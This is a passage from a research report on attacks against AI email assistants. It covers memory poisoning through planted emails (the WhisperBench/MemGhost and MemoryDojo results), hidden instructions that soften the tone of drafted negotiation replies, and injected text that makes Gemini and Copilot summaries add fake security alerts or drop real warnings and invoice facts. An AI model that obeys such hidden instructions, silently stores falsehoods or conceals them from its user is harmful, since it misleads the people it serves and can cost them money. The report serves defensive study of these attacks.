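Deleting the email does not help if the assistant has already saved the false claim. How often the claim affects later drafts depends on where it was saved. Some agents keep notes in files that the software loads at the start of every session, so a false note is present whenever the agent writes a draft. Others keep memories in a searchable database and load only the entries that match the current request. A false entry there must be retrieved by a search, as a planted email must, but it is ranked against the agent's own notes instead of years of correspondence.

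The assistant can save the falsehood while doing everything else correctly. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) points out that this kind of attack takes over only the act of saving. In March, the manager could receive an accurate summary of the price list and have no reason to doubt it. This makes the attack harder to recognise than an email that triggers a strange message. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

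Saving the text also changes its apparent source. In one scenario from *AgentLAB* (2026), a set of tests for multi-step attacks, an agent reads hidden text in a routine email and stores it as a "user preference". Stored this way, the supplier's claim about the manager looks like something she said herself. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes earlier work in which the source was web pages rather than emails. Agents stored instructions from malicious pages while searching the web and behaved differently when they later retrieved them.

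### WhisperBench and MemGhost

Zhang and colleagues ran the most complete test of this attack through email. They built a benchmark, WhisperBench, and a system called MemGhost that writes the attack emails. WhisperBench's 108 cases cover health and safety, financial loss, the accuracy of information, cybersecurity and disruption to work. Each case includes an inbox with one malicious email among ordinary ones, a false fact or preference for the agent to store, a question for a later session, and a guide for scoring the answer.

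The researchers ran a real mail server in an isolated test environment, and the agent fetched messages from it with an ordinary email tool. They asked the later question in a new session that did not contain the email, so any effect had to come through the agent's memory.

The benchmark combines the three conditions for a successful attack (storage, concealment and later effect) in one rate:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \, C_i \, E_i$$

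- $N$ is the number of cases.
- $S_i$ is 1 if the agent stored the falsehood in case $i$ as something it could use again, and 0 if it did not.
- $C_i$ is 1 if nothing the agent showed the user revealed the attempt. A warning, a mention of the false claim or a notice that the memory had changed would make it 0.
- $E_i$ is 1 if the stored falsehood changed the agent's behaviour in the later session.

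Because the formula multiplies the three values, a failure at any point makes the whole case a failure.

The concealment condition depends on what users can see. Zhang and colleagues assume that users do not see the model's intermediate reasoning or tool calls, because products such as OpenClaw hide these by default. They also assume that users do not routinely inspect the agent's memory, which may be stored in server files or in a database that is hard for a person to read. Users do see every ordinary reply, progress message, question and status report. These assumptions seem reasonable for a busy purchasing manager, but the second would fail for a user who checks saved memories.

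The researchers used 52 cases to develop MemGhost and kept 56 for testing. In the main tests, they attacked OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a toolkit for developers. They tested each agent in both background and foreground runs.

| Agent and model | Type of run | Stored | Concealed | Changed later behaviour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
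| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

One email was enough in 49 of 56 background cases with GPT-5.4 and in 40 of 56 with Sonnet 4.6. Background runs were more dangerous for both models, partly because the agent may finish one without messaging the user.

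GPT-5.4 stored nearly every falsehood. Sonnet 4.6 stored fewer, but almost every one it stored later changed its behaviour. Sonnet's storage and concealment rates are identical, which suggests that when it did not store a falsehood, its reply usually exposed the attempt.

On four other models, the success rate ranged from 75.0% to 91.1% in the background and from 21.4% to 76.8% in the foreground. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest foreground rate, even though it stored the falsehood in 98.2% of foreground cases, because it tended to include its reasoning in its replies, where the user could read it. Zhang and colleagues warn that users may find these attacks harder to spot as developers train agents to work quietly and answer concisely.

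Simple attack emails did much worse. None of the five that the researchers wrote by hand, based on well-known prompt injections, succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. This fits the low obedience rates that Khodayari and colleagues measured on web pages, where the injected text was mostly just as blunt. However, the plainest hand-written email succeeded in 78.6% of background cases on a cheaper model, Grok 4.1 Fast, so the manager's safety from crude attacks would depend on which model her assistant used.

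Success also depended on the subject of the false memory. In the cybersecurity cases, agents often stored the falsehood but did not act on it, probably because the models' safety training discouraged the action. For financial loss, the category that fits the supplier's false claim, agents acted on the falsehood almost as often as they stored it. A preference for accepting a price rise looks like ordinary business, so safety training does little to stop a model from acting on it.

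The attack also worked on other agents and with a different memory system. With GPT-5.4 in the background, the same emails succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes, two agents built differently from OpenClaw. When the researchers replaced the files that OpenClaw and Hermes load in every session with Mem0, a searchable memory database, the success rate was 85.7% on both.

The attack was much harder to conceal when the user asked the agent to say what it had checked and done. The foreground success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% for the Claude agent with Sonnet 4.6. But OpenClaw still stored the falsehood in 67.9% of cases, so although the user would usually learn that something had happened, they would have to find and delete the entry.

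There are several reasons not to read 87.5% as the chance that a malicious email would succeed against a real firm:

- The benchmark favours falsehoods that work. The researchers wrote 200 candidate cases, put each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 in which it changed the agent's behaviour.
- A language model judged whether the agent's replies gave the attack away. No real users took part, so the tests do not measure what people would notice.
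- Every malicious email was already in the inbox. The tests did not include spam filters or a company's other mail defences, though a genuine supplier's email would normally pass these anyway.
- The emails contained only text, and the researchers did not follow the agents over weeks of use.

Because of some of these limits, the tests could understate the real risk. For example, attachments, images and calendar invitations might give attackers more ways to reach the assistant.

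### Promotional attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that it had reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to alter an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in industries including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

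Most of these prompts reached the assistant through a link the user clicked, unlike the hidden text in the supplier's email. A company would put a button on its website that offered to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some links of this kind arrived by email. The assistant received the instruction as if the user had typed it, so a safeguard against instructions in outside content might miss it.

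Microsoft counted attempts but did not publish a success rate. It found that results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The study is good evidence that businesses want to influence what assistants remember, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons, so it is easy to try.

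Most of the prompts were mild, such as instructions to cite the company as an authority, but the most aggressive ones inserted whole passages of marketing copy. Even a mild entry could affect a purchase. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks one of these buttons on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company behind the button, and the finance chief's firm signs a contract with it worth millions.

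### One false preference, from March to June

The purchasing manager's case could happen in much the same way without a click. One morning in March, her assistant checks new mail in the background. It reads the price list, records that she accepts rises of up to 5% from this supplier, and sends her no message because nothing is urgent. She files the price list and later deletes it. In June the supplier offers to renew at 5% more, and she asks for a draft reply. The software adds the saved preference to the model's input along with the offer, and the model writes a courteous acceptance.

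Zhang and colleagues tested the main steps of this sequence, but not the three months in between. By June the assistant would have saved many other notes, which could crowd out the false one or contradict it. The best evidence on this point comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which followed agents through 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each sequence ran for 3 to 60 sessions, and the researchers inserted the malicious text only once in each. In 31 sequences, the agent started with an average of 48 earlier conversations in its memory.

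All five memory systems tested were susceptible, though the effect on later behaviour differed substantially between them. Tailoring the malicious text to each system raised its success by roughly 2% to 31%. The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model than those in WhisperBench. The test sequences covered many sessions but not a long period of calendar time, so they do not show what would happen if a developer's software discarded or merged old notes every month.

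Yang and colleagues use two figures to measure how far a single insertion spreads. The first is the share of sequences in which the attacker's goal was achieved at least once after the insertion, and the second is the share of all later tasks in which it was achieved. If the false preference affects one of the manager's 20 later drafts, her sequence counts fully in the first figure, but only 5% of her tasks count in the second. The supplier still gets what it wanted if that one draft is the renewal letter.

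Yang and colleagues also distinguish two ways a falsehood can survive. In persistence, the agent keeps retrieving the entry it first saved. In propagation, it acts on that entry and then saves a new note that repeats or builds on it. For example, the manager's assistant might use the false preference in an April reply about a small packaging order, then record that she accepted a 3% rise without negotiating. If she discovers and deletes the March entry in May, the April note remains and looks like a record of her own decision.

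The wording may also change, because many memory systems rewrite what they store. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for reworded and partial versions of the malicious text as well as exact copies. An investigator who searched the assistant's memory only for sentences from the supplier's email could miss the entry that shaped the June draft.

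## Changing the tone of drafted messages

In the last example, a false memory led the purchasing manager's assistant to accept a 5% price rise. An attacker could also leave the price alone and change the tone of her request. Suppose the supplier's March email had caused the assistant to record that she likes to keep things friendly with this supplier and dislikes pressing people. Her June draft would contain the right price, quantity and deadline, but it would sound as if she expected to concede.

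In tone manipulation, an attacker changes the warmth, firmness, urgency or hedging of a message but leaves its stated facts intact. Hedging means weakening a statement with words such as "perhaps". The facts include the terms of any deal, such as prices, dates, conditions and limits.

### Testing the definition on draft sentences

These invented sentences show how the manager might have written to the supplier and how a poisoned assistant might write the same thing.

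| What changes | The manager's wording | The altered draft |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Thank you for your offer. We propose to renew at 400,000. | Thank you so much for your kind offer! We would be delighted to renew at 400,000. |
| Firmness | We are offering 400,000 for the renewal. | We were hoping you might look at our offer of 400,000 for the renewal. |
| Urgency | Please reply by Friday. | Please do reply by Friday, as we are anxious to get this settled. |
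| Hedging | The 5% rise is a problem for us. | The 5% rise is perhaps a bit of a problem for us. |

One way to check a pair is to list every price, date, quantity, condition and commitment in each version. If the lists match, the versions differ only in tone. All four pairs pass, but the urgent one is borderline because the supplier reads that the manager is anxious, which may be untrue.

Other changes look like changes of tone but alter what the message says. Changing "We cannot go above 400,000" to "We would rather not go above 400,000" turns a limit into a preference. Changing "Another supplier has quoted 388,000" to "We may look at other suppliers" removes a fact the manager was relying on. Either change could cost her more than a softer tone would, but she can catch it by comparing the draft with her notes. A change in tone alone is harder to catch because she has no similar record of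 how firm she meant to sound.

The definition also depends on who caused the change. If the manager herself picks a friendly tone, that is her own decision, even if it turns out to be expensive. Language models also tend to write politely without any attack, so a poisoned draft could be identical to an ordinary one. An investigator would have to look for other evidence, such as a stored preference that the manager never expressed or drafts to one supplier that are consistently softer than her drafts to others.

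In *Killer Apps*, Feldman, Dant and Foulds (2024) used a language model to change the facts in a real business email, rather than its tone. They wanted to know whether such a model could sabotage an organisation by making its correspondence slightly wrong. An American manual from the Second World War, which encouraged citizens in enemy territory to misfile documents and hold needless meetings, inspired the idea. They took an email from the Enron archive in which a Duke Energy employee asked Enron for documents about the Lincoln power plant, and told GPT-4 to change the names, shift the dates and make the email longer and more complicated.

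GPT-4 renamed the plant Washington, changed the name of a testing firm and moved an emissions test from May to June 2000. It also added two requests for documents, including one for five years of safety reports. Some words became more formal ("plant" became "facility"), but the email still read like a routine business request.

Feldman and colleagues argue that victims would struggle to tell such changes from ordinary bureaucratic confusion. They report no test with human readers, so this is their judgement. Someone at Enron who knew the plant might have noticed the wrong name immediately. The demonstration is good evidence that a model can rewrite business email in detail on request, but not evidence about tone or what readers notice.

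### The argument for a financial loss

The argument that tone manipulation could cost the manager's firm money has four premises:

1. An attacker can shift the tone of the assistant's drafts.
2. The manager sends the draft without undoing the shift.
3. The supplier responds to the tone.
4. The supplier's response leaves the firm with a worse result.

If any of these four claims is false, the firm loses nothing. The evidence comes from separate experiments with different people, models and goods, and no published experiment appears to have tested all four together.

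### Getting the tone into the draft

An attacker might be able to change how firm drafted replies are through the model's training, but model spinning and the slanted training examples of Yan and colleagues changed sentiment. Sentiment is only loosely related to firmness, since a reply can praise a supplier warmly and still refuse its price.

Memory looks like an easier route because the attacker only needs the assistant to store one sentence about how the manager likes to write. The MemGhost emails usually planted a false entry successfully, and a preference for friendly wording looks even more ordinary than a preference for accepting price rises. If the assistant keeps a style guide, a false line there would work the same way.

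An assistant given such an instruction is likely to follow it. The best evidence comes from *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). It describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for its emphasis on warmth. Agents whose instructions scored higher thanked their counterparts more often (a correlation of 0.67) and used more positive language and more tentative phrasing.

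The main objection is that, as of late 2026, nobody has publicly documented an attack that altered the tone of a user's negotiation through a deployed email assistant. In the competition, the agents' own designers openly gave the instructions, and the MemGhost cases concerned matters such as health, money and security.

This lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A manager who gets a slightly worse price after a courteous exchange of emails has no reason to report a security incident, so nobody would look for a cause in her assistant's memory. Without such reports, any estimate of how common or costly the attack is has to rest on experiments designed for other purposes.

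### From draft to sent message

The manager can rewrite any sentence before approving the draft, but Google's figure for Help me write suggests that many people rely on such drafts.

Whether the user corrects an altered tone may depend on whether the message was made warmer or tougher. Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, asked people to write to the seller of a used iPhone listed at $155 and offer $115. The researchers told some participants to be warm and friendly and others to be tough and firm, then analysed 355 messages. The warm messages were longer, averaging 53 words against 38, and contained more greetings, thanks and indirect requests. Participants told to be tough used more direct commands and contradicted the seller more often.

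Of the people who wrote warm messages, 74% said the result was about as nice as what they would have written without instructions. Only 30% of those who wrote tough messages said the same. A hardened draft would therefore be more likely than a softened one to seem out of character.

A softened draft may also look like good advice. In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues showed 144 people pairs of opening messages from an earlier negotiation, one warm and one tough, and paid them 10 cents for each correct guess about which buyer had got the better deal. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They were right 33% of the time when they chose the warm message and 73% when they chose the tough one. If the manager also mistakenly believes that a warm message gets a better deal, she may think the assistant has improved her draft by softening it.

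Research suggests that people adopt the opinions and tone of the text that writing assistants offer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) studied smart replies, the short ready-made answers in many messaging programs. People who used them wrote more positively, and their conversation partners rated them as more cooperative. However, people suspected of using them got worse ratings, so a supplier who thinks a machine wrote the manager's friendly reply may give her little credit for it.

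The participants in these two studies had much less at stake than a buyer with a contract worth 400,000. Such a buyer might read her draft several times or ask a colleague to read it, and an experienced negotiator may have firm views about wording. Researchers still need to test this by giving professional buyers a draft with an altered tone and counting how many correct it.

### How counterparts react to tone

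According to one economic argument, a rational supplier should ignore an email's tone and look only at the offer. Anyone can write a friendly or a stern email at no cost, so the tone gives the supplier no reliable information. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Experiments with people do not support this view. *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) compared two predictions. If emotions are contagious, a seller who faces an angry buyer should become angry too and concede less. If sellers treat emotion as information, they should concede more, because an angry buyer seems unlikely to compromise and the talks might fail.

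*Emotion in social conflict* (van Kleef, 2004) describes the first experiment, in which 128 students negotiated by computer over the sale of a batch of mobile phones. Each student played the seller and had to agree a price, a warranty period and a service contract with the buyer, a computer program that made everyone the same series of offers over six rounds. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the students read a statement of the buyer's intentions that expressed anger, happiness or, for a control group, no emotion. Since the offers were identical, any difference in the students' behaviour came from the statements.

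The students conceded more to the angry buyer than to the happy one. In the second experiment, the researchers traced this to "tracking", in which negotiators use the other side's emotion to estimate its limit. An angry buyer seems close to the most they will pay, while a happy buyer seems able to pay more.

Tracking explains how a draft with correct facts could cost the manager money. Her email says nothing about her ceiling price, but if the altered tone makes her sound delighted and eager, the supplier may guess that the ceiling is high and ask for more.

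The students believed they were reading the buyer's emotion in a private statement, without the buyer's knowledge. A supplier believes the manager chose to send her email, and so may treat its tone as a tactic. Anger also doesn't always win concessions. In some later experiments, people cooperated more after positive emotions than after negative ones, and the effect depended partly on whether the emotion was directed at the offer or at the person.

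Jeong and colleagues ran a test much closer to ordinary email. They wrote to 775 people selling used iPhones on Craigslist, an American classified ads site, and offered each of them 80% of the asking price in either a warm or a tough message. About 31% of each group agreed to some reduction, so tone made no difference to whether sellers would bargain. Those who agreed gave an average of 75% of the requested discount in response to tough messages and 66% in response to warm ones.

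The researchers put the difference at $35 per phone, based on an average price of $435, but their other figures imply much less. A 20% discount on a $435 phone is $87, and nine percentage points of that is about $8, or 1.8% of the asking price.

They found a larger effect in a laboratory, where pairs of people bargained by text chat over an antique sugar bowl. Every buyer opened with an offer of $250, in either a warm or a tough style. Warm buyers paid $397 on average, about 15% more than the $347 that tough buyers paid. The gap appeared with the sellers' first counteroffers, which averaged $471 to warm buyers and $414 to tough ones. Sellers did not enjoy dealing with the tough buyers any less, and they were about equally satisfied with the outcome.

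A separate group of raters judged the tough opening messages much more dominant than the warm ones. Jeong and colleagues suggest that sellers take politeness as a sign that the buyer depends on the deal. This fits the tracking explanation, but to avoid interrupting the bargaining, they did not ask the sellers themselves how dominant the buyers seemed.

The 15% figure warrants caution. The researchers excluded 28 of the 98 pairs, mostly because of software faults or because buyers had not made the required offer. The participants also had a lot of room to bargain, since buyers earned a bonus for any price below $500 and sellers for any price above $300. Companies that know a product's market price would have less room to bargain.

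The manager's sex could matter as well. Earlier research found that people penalise women who behave in ways they regard as typically male, so a firm style may be less effective when the reader knows that a woman wrote the message. The researchers chose the name "Riley Johnson" for the messages to Craigslist sellers because it could belong to a man or a woman, but the manager's supplier knows she is a woman. She would lose less from a softer email if a firm one would have gained her less.

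The paper's data also call for caution because one of its four authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of data fraud in other work, which she denies. The other three told Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data for papers she worked on, that she had not helped collect the data for any of these studies. In November 2023 one of them, Michael Yeomans, announced a full independent audit of the paper.

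### When the supplier also uses an AI

The supplier might have an AI agent read the manager's email and propose a reply, and findings about people may not apply to it. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4 bargain with one another and gave some of them a personality. An agent that pretended to be desperate could improve its payoff by 20% against a standard GPT-4. In the sugar bowl experiment, however, the sellers seem to have exploited buyers who sounded weak.

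Bianchi and colleagues also told some agents to be sly and to insult their opponents. In a game about how to split $100, the insulting agent won 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was only about $49, similar to that of an agent with no assigned personality, because many games ended without a deal and paid nothing. The personalities may have changed the agents' offers as well as their wording, so the results do not show the effect of tone alone. The agents also ran on GPT-4, which is several generations old.

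*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which AI agents bargain over a price with a simulated counterpart. The counterpart's messages contain cues about its mood and strategy, but the cues never alter the price it offers. In some versions of the test they reliably indicate how it will bargain, and in others they do not. Of the 13 agents tested, the most advanced nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how well they used the cues and in how good a price they got. How a supplier's agent would react to a softened email probably depends on which model it uses.

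### Why experiments disagree about warmth

The AI competition seems to contradict the iPhone and sugar bowl results. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair sale, a tenancy and a job offer, making about 120,000 negotiations in all. The chair sale was distributive, meaning that one side's gain was the other's loss. The tenancy and the job offer were integrative, meaning that they involved several issues and both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them.

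Warm agents reached agreement more often in both kinds of negotiation and earned more points overall in the integrative ones. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, while dominant agents earned more.

Much of the disagreement comes from how often negotiations failed. TERMS-Bench splits a negotiator's average gain into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = P(\text{deal}) \times \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{deal}]$$

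Here $u$ is what the negotiator gains, or zero if there is no deal. $P(\text{deal})$ is the chance of a deal, and $\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{deal}]$ is the average gain when there is one. Warmth seems to raise the chance of a deal but lower the gain from it. In the sugar bowl experiment, only 3 of the 70 pairs failed to agree, so warmth could prevent very few failures and only lowered the buyers' gains. Failures were more common in the competition, where even the best all-round agent, which had one of the highest rates of agreement, reached a deal in only 81% of its negotiations.

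The studies also defined their styles differently. Jeong and colleagues compared warm and friendly people with tough and firm ones, so their results cannot show whether the warm buyers did worse because they were warm or because they were not firm. Vaccaro and colleagues scored warmth and dominance separately, so an agent could score high on both. The best all-round agent ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and in the 97th for the impression it left on its counterparts. This suggests that the manager could send a friendlier draft without getting a worse deal, if the draft stayed firm about the price.

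Another difference is that every sugar bowl buyer had to open at $250, while the competition's agents could offer what they liked. Some of the warm agents may therefore have earned less because they made more generous offers. The researchers also did not assign warmth at random, so the people who wrote warm instructions may have given their agents better or worse advice on other matters.

For the manager, which tone is better depends on how much the company needs the deal. In an invented example, a firm tone gives her an 80% chance of renewing at 400,000, and a soft tone gives her a 95% chance of renewing at 412,000. Her gain from a deal is the difference between the price and the most the company would pay before switching suppliers.

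| Most the firm would pay | Average gain with a firm tone | Average gain with a soft tone |
|---|---|---|
| 450,000 | 40,000 | 36,100 |
| 500,000 | 80,000 | 83,600 |

The soft tone loses money on average if the firm has a good alternative, but makes money if the alternative is poor, because a failed negotiation would then be so expensive. A renewal between companies that have worked together for years seldom collapses, so it is more like the sugar bowl sale than the competition, and a softened draft would more often hurt the manager than help her.

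The change in tone would also depend on the attacker's aim. A dishonest supplier who wants a higher price would gain from a meek draft. A rival who wants the renewal to fail would gain from a cold or hostile one, although the manager would be more likely to notice it.

### A 3% worse price

Suppose the softened draft leads the supplier to hold out for a price 3% higher than it would otherwise have accepted. On a contract worth 400,000, the firm would pay an extra 12,000.

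The 3% is an assumption, since no experiment has measured the effect of tone on a supply contract. The 1.8% difference on Craigslist would come to 7,200 on this contract, and the 15% from the sugar bowl experiment would come to 60,000. The higher figure is hard to believe for a renewal, because both sides know last year's price. Even the lower one comes from strangers who expected to deal with each other only once. The manager and her supplier will probably negotiate again next year, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that warmth may have different effects when negotiators remember earlier encounters. A friendly email that loses the firm money now might get it a faster delivery later.

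The 12,000 is also what the firm loses if everything goes the attacker's way. Suppose the assistant softens every draft to this supplier, but the manager restores the firm wording half the time, and a soft email raises the price in only one negotiation out of three. The average loss is then:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 12{,}000 = 2{,}000$$

This is a small sum for one contract, but a supplier who used the same attack on 50 customers of this size would gain 100,000 a year. Each customer would see only its own result and would need many negotiations to distinguish a 3% shift from ordinary variation. In the sugar bowl experiment, the gap between the two styles was $50, but prices had a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of $52 among tough buyers and $76 among warm ones.

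## Hiding real security warnings and inventing false ones

An attacker who softens the purchasing manager's drafts misleads her supplier. An attacker can also mislead the manager herself, by changing what her assistant tells her about her own mail. Suppose the supplier's renewal offer arrives with new bank details, and a colleague in accounts replies to the thread: "The new account is in a different name. Please don't approve anything until I have phoned them." The manager is busy and relies on her assistant to tell her what is in the thread. An attack on the assistant could have any of four outcomes:

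| Outcome | What the manager finds |
|---|---|
| Warning omitted | The summary reads: "The supplier has sent its renewal terms and new bank details." |
| Warning softened | The summary reads: "Accounts has a small query about the bank details." |
| Warning filed out of sight | The colleague's email is in a folder she never opens. |
| False warning added | The summary describes the thread correctly, then adds that someone has broken into her account and gives a number to call. |

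A poisoned assistant can suppress a real warning by omitting, softening or misfiling it, or fabricate a false one. An attacker might want both, for example to remove the colleague's warning and insert a request to approve the new account.

### Why suppression is harder to show

A researcher can demonstrate a fabricated warning with one screenshot, because nobody will think that a phone number the researcher hid in the email appeared in the summary by chance.

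Suppression leaves no such trace, because the evidence is missing text. Every summary leaves things out, and a model may drop the colleague's warning simply because the thread is long. To show that an attack caused the omission, a researcher has to decide beforehand that a good summary would include the warning, then compare many summaries of the same thread with and without the attack. The effect of the attack is the difference between two rates:

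$$\Delta = P(\text{warning missing} \mid \text{attack}) - P(\text{warning missing} \mid \text{no attack})$$

If a security warning is missing from 30 of 100 summaries with the attack and from 25 of 100 without it, the difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. Softened warnings are even harder to measure, because the researcher also needs a rule for how strong the wording has to be. Misfiled warnings are easier to measure, because the message is still in some folder and any filter that moved it is in the mailbox settings.

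An investigator who arrives after a real loss has a harder task than the researcher, because there may be only one summary to examine and the assistant's supplier may have updated the model since. This may partly explain why the best-known demonstrations on commercial email assistants show false warnings rather than missing ones.

### False warnings in Gemini and Copilot

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes an attack that a researcher reported to 0DIN, a platform that rewards people for finding flaws in AI products. The researcher sent an email containing text that Gmail displayed as blank space. When the recipient asked Gemini to summarise the message, Gemini added a warning that someone had compromised the recipient's Gmail password and gave a phone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, so mail filters had little to examine.

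The attack worked because Gemini received the email's underlying code, which included the invisible text. The text also claimed to come from an administrator, and Figueroa argues that this led Gemini to give it higher priority. He reports no test without the claim, so the claim may not have been necessary. 0DIN rated the social impact as moderate. An attacker could send the email in bulk, but each victim would have to ask for a summary and act on it.

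Google had already published defences against similar attacks, which researchers first reported in 2024. A Google spokesman told IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) that the company trains its models to resist such attacks by staging them itself, and that he had not yet seen attackers use this tactic. Kev Breen, who researches threats at the security company Immersive, found that the attack still worked on 15 July, five days after 0DIN published it. In his trial, Gemini's summary included the false warning, but it began with a statement that the email had a hidden warning in its signature, which would have given a careful reader good reason to doubt the warning.

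Permiso, another security company, found that the result could depend on which part of a product the user opened. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, which Permiso published in March 2026, describes how its researchers added instructions to emails and asked for summaries through three Copilot interfaces.

| Interface | What Copilot did |
|---|---|
| Summarize button in Outlook | Refused when the instruction was obvious. With longer, more realistic emails, it sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the injected text. |
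| Copilot chat pane in Outlook | Usually ignored the instruction or refused to follow it, but obeyed in some instances, depending on the email program. |
| Copilot in Teams | Was the most likely to give a normal summary followed by the attacker's text. |

Permiso gives no counts, so "sometimes" could mean one run in three or one in thirty. It also doesn't explain why the interfaces differed. Each may prepare an email differently before passing it to the model. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, notes that in general hidden text reaches a model only if the tool includes it when extracting the message. Whatever the cause, a refusal in one interface gives limited protection, because a manager whose request to summarise the supplier's email is refused in Outlook may ask Copilot in Teams instead.

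The researchers then used the same method to produce a false security alert. Below an ordinary summary, Copilot displayed a notice about a sign-in from an unrecognised device, with a link to secure the account. In *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, Underhill (2026) reports that Andi Ahmeti, who discovered the flaw, said the text became much more convincing once it appeared inside the assistant. This was Ahmeti's impression, as Permiso did not test whether users believed the alert.

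Permiso reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 January. Microsoft reproduced it within five days, began releasing fixes by 17 February and finished on 11 March. It published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 the next day. According to Permiso, Microsoft had traced part of the problem to the way certain programs displayed content and handled links. It is unclear from Permiso's account whether the fixes made Copilot less likely to repeat injected text or only made the links in its output safer.

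Microsoft's advisory *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026) rates the flaw "Important" and classifies it as information disclosure, because a convincing false message could persuade someone to click a link that leaks data. It rates the possible loss of confidentiality as major and the loss of integrity as limited. These ratings suit an alert with a link, but they would understate the harm from one like the Gemini warning, which asked the victim to phone a number. The advisory lists 20 affected apps: Outlook for Mac and 19 apps for phones and tablets. Customers had to install the updates, so anyone still using an old version could have remained exposed after Microsoft released them.

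### Phishing written for the reader and the assistant

The Gemini and Copilot cases were demonstrations, and Permiso's researchers told Underhill that their findings did not indicate widespread exploitation. In October 2026 Barracuda, which sells email security, described a real campaign. Each email in it had two targets, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

The recipient saw a message with a password-protected attachment and the password in the text. The password protection made the file harder for conventional security tools to inspect, and opening it would lead to stolen login details or malicious software. The email also contained hidden instructions for any AI assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent. A recipient who had ignored the message might then find it in a summary of the day's important mail.

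The sample Barracuda examined looked like internal email. The sender and recipient addresses were the same, the message came from a public-sector domain, and its spam score marked it as trusted. An assistant that gave extra weight to familiar senders could have ranked it highly even without the hidden instructions.

Calling a phishing email legitimate is close to hiding a warning, since an accurate summary should raise suspicion. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority action, a change to a vendor's payment details. For the purchasing manager, the summary of a routine invoice would begin with an instruction to update the supplier's bank account. She would find no such request if she opened the email, but the summary is meant to make opening it unnecessary.

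Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and it has a commercial interest in publicizing threats that its products address. Infosecurity Magazine's account describes no case in which an assistant obeyed the instructions or a company lost money. The report is therefore evidence that attackers are trying this, but not that they succeed. Steve Wilson co-chairs an AI security project at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks. He told ReversingLabs that he sees signs that attackers are experimenting with indirect prompt injection, but no evidence that it has become a routine, large-scale technique in email.

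### Facts missing from an invoice summary

The closest measurement of omission in email comes from Forcepoint, also a security company. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a summarising tool he built for Outlook using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. He prepared two versions of an invoice email whose only visible difference was a slightly larger gap before the sign-off. One contained 472 characters of invisible text, with a false amount and date and an instruction not to mention the visible version.

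Gibney decided what to count before he ran the test, then summarised each version ten times.

| Content of the summary | Ordinary email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| False amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date of 3 September | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of the real contact | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline of 21 August | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The test included a clean version, so the rates with and without the attack can be compared. They differed by 100 percentage points for both the contact and the deadline. None of the altered summaries mentioned the hidden instructions or the conflicting figures, so a reader had no sign that anything was missing.

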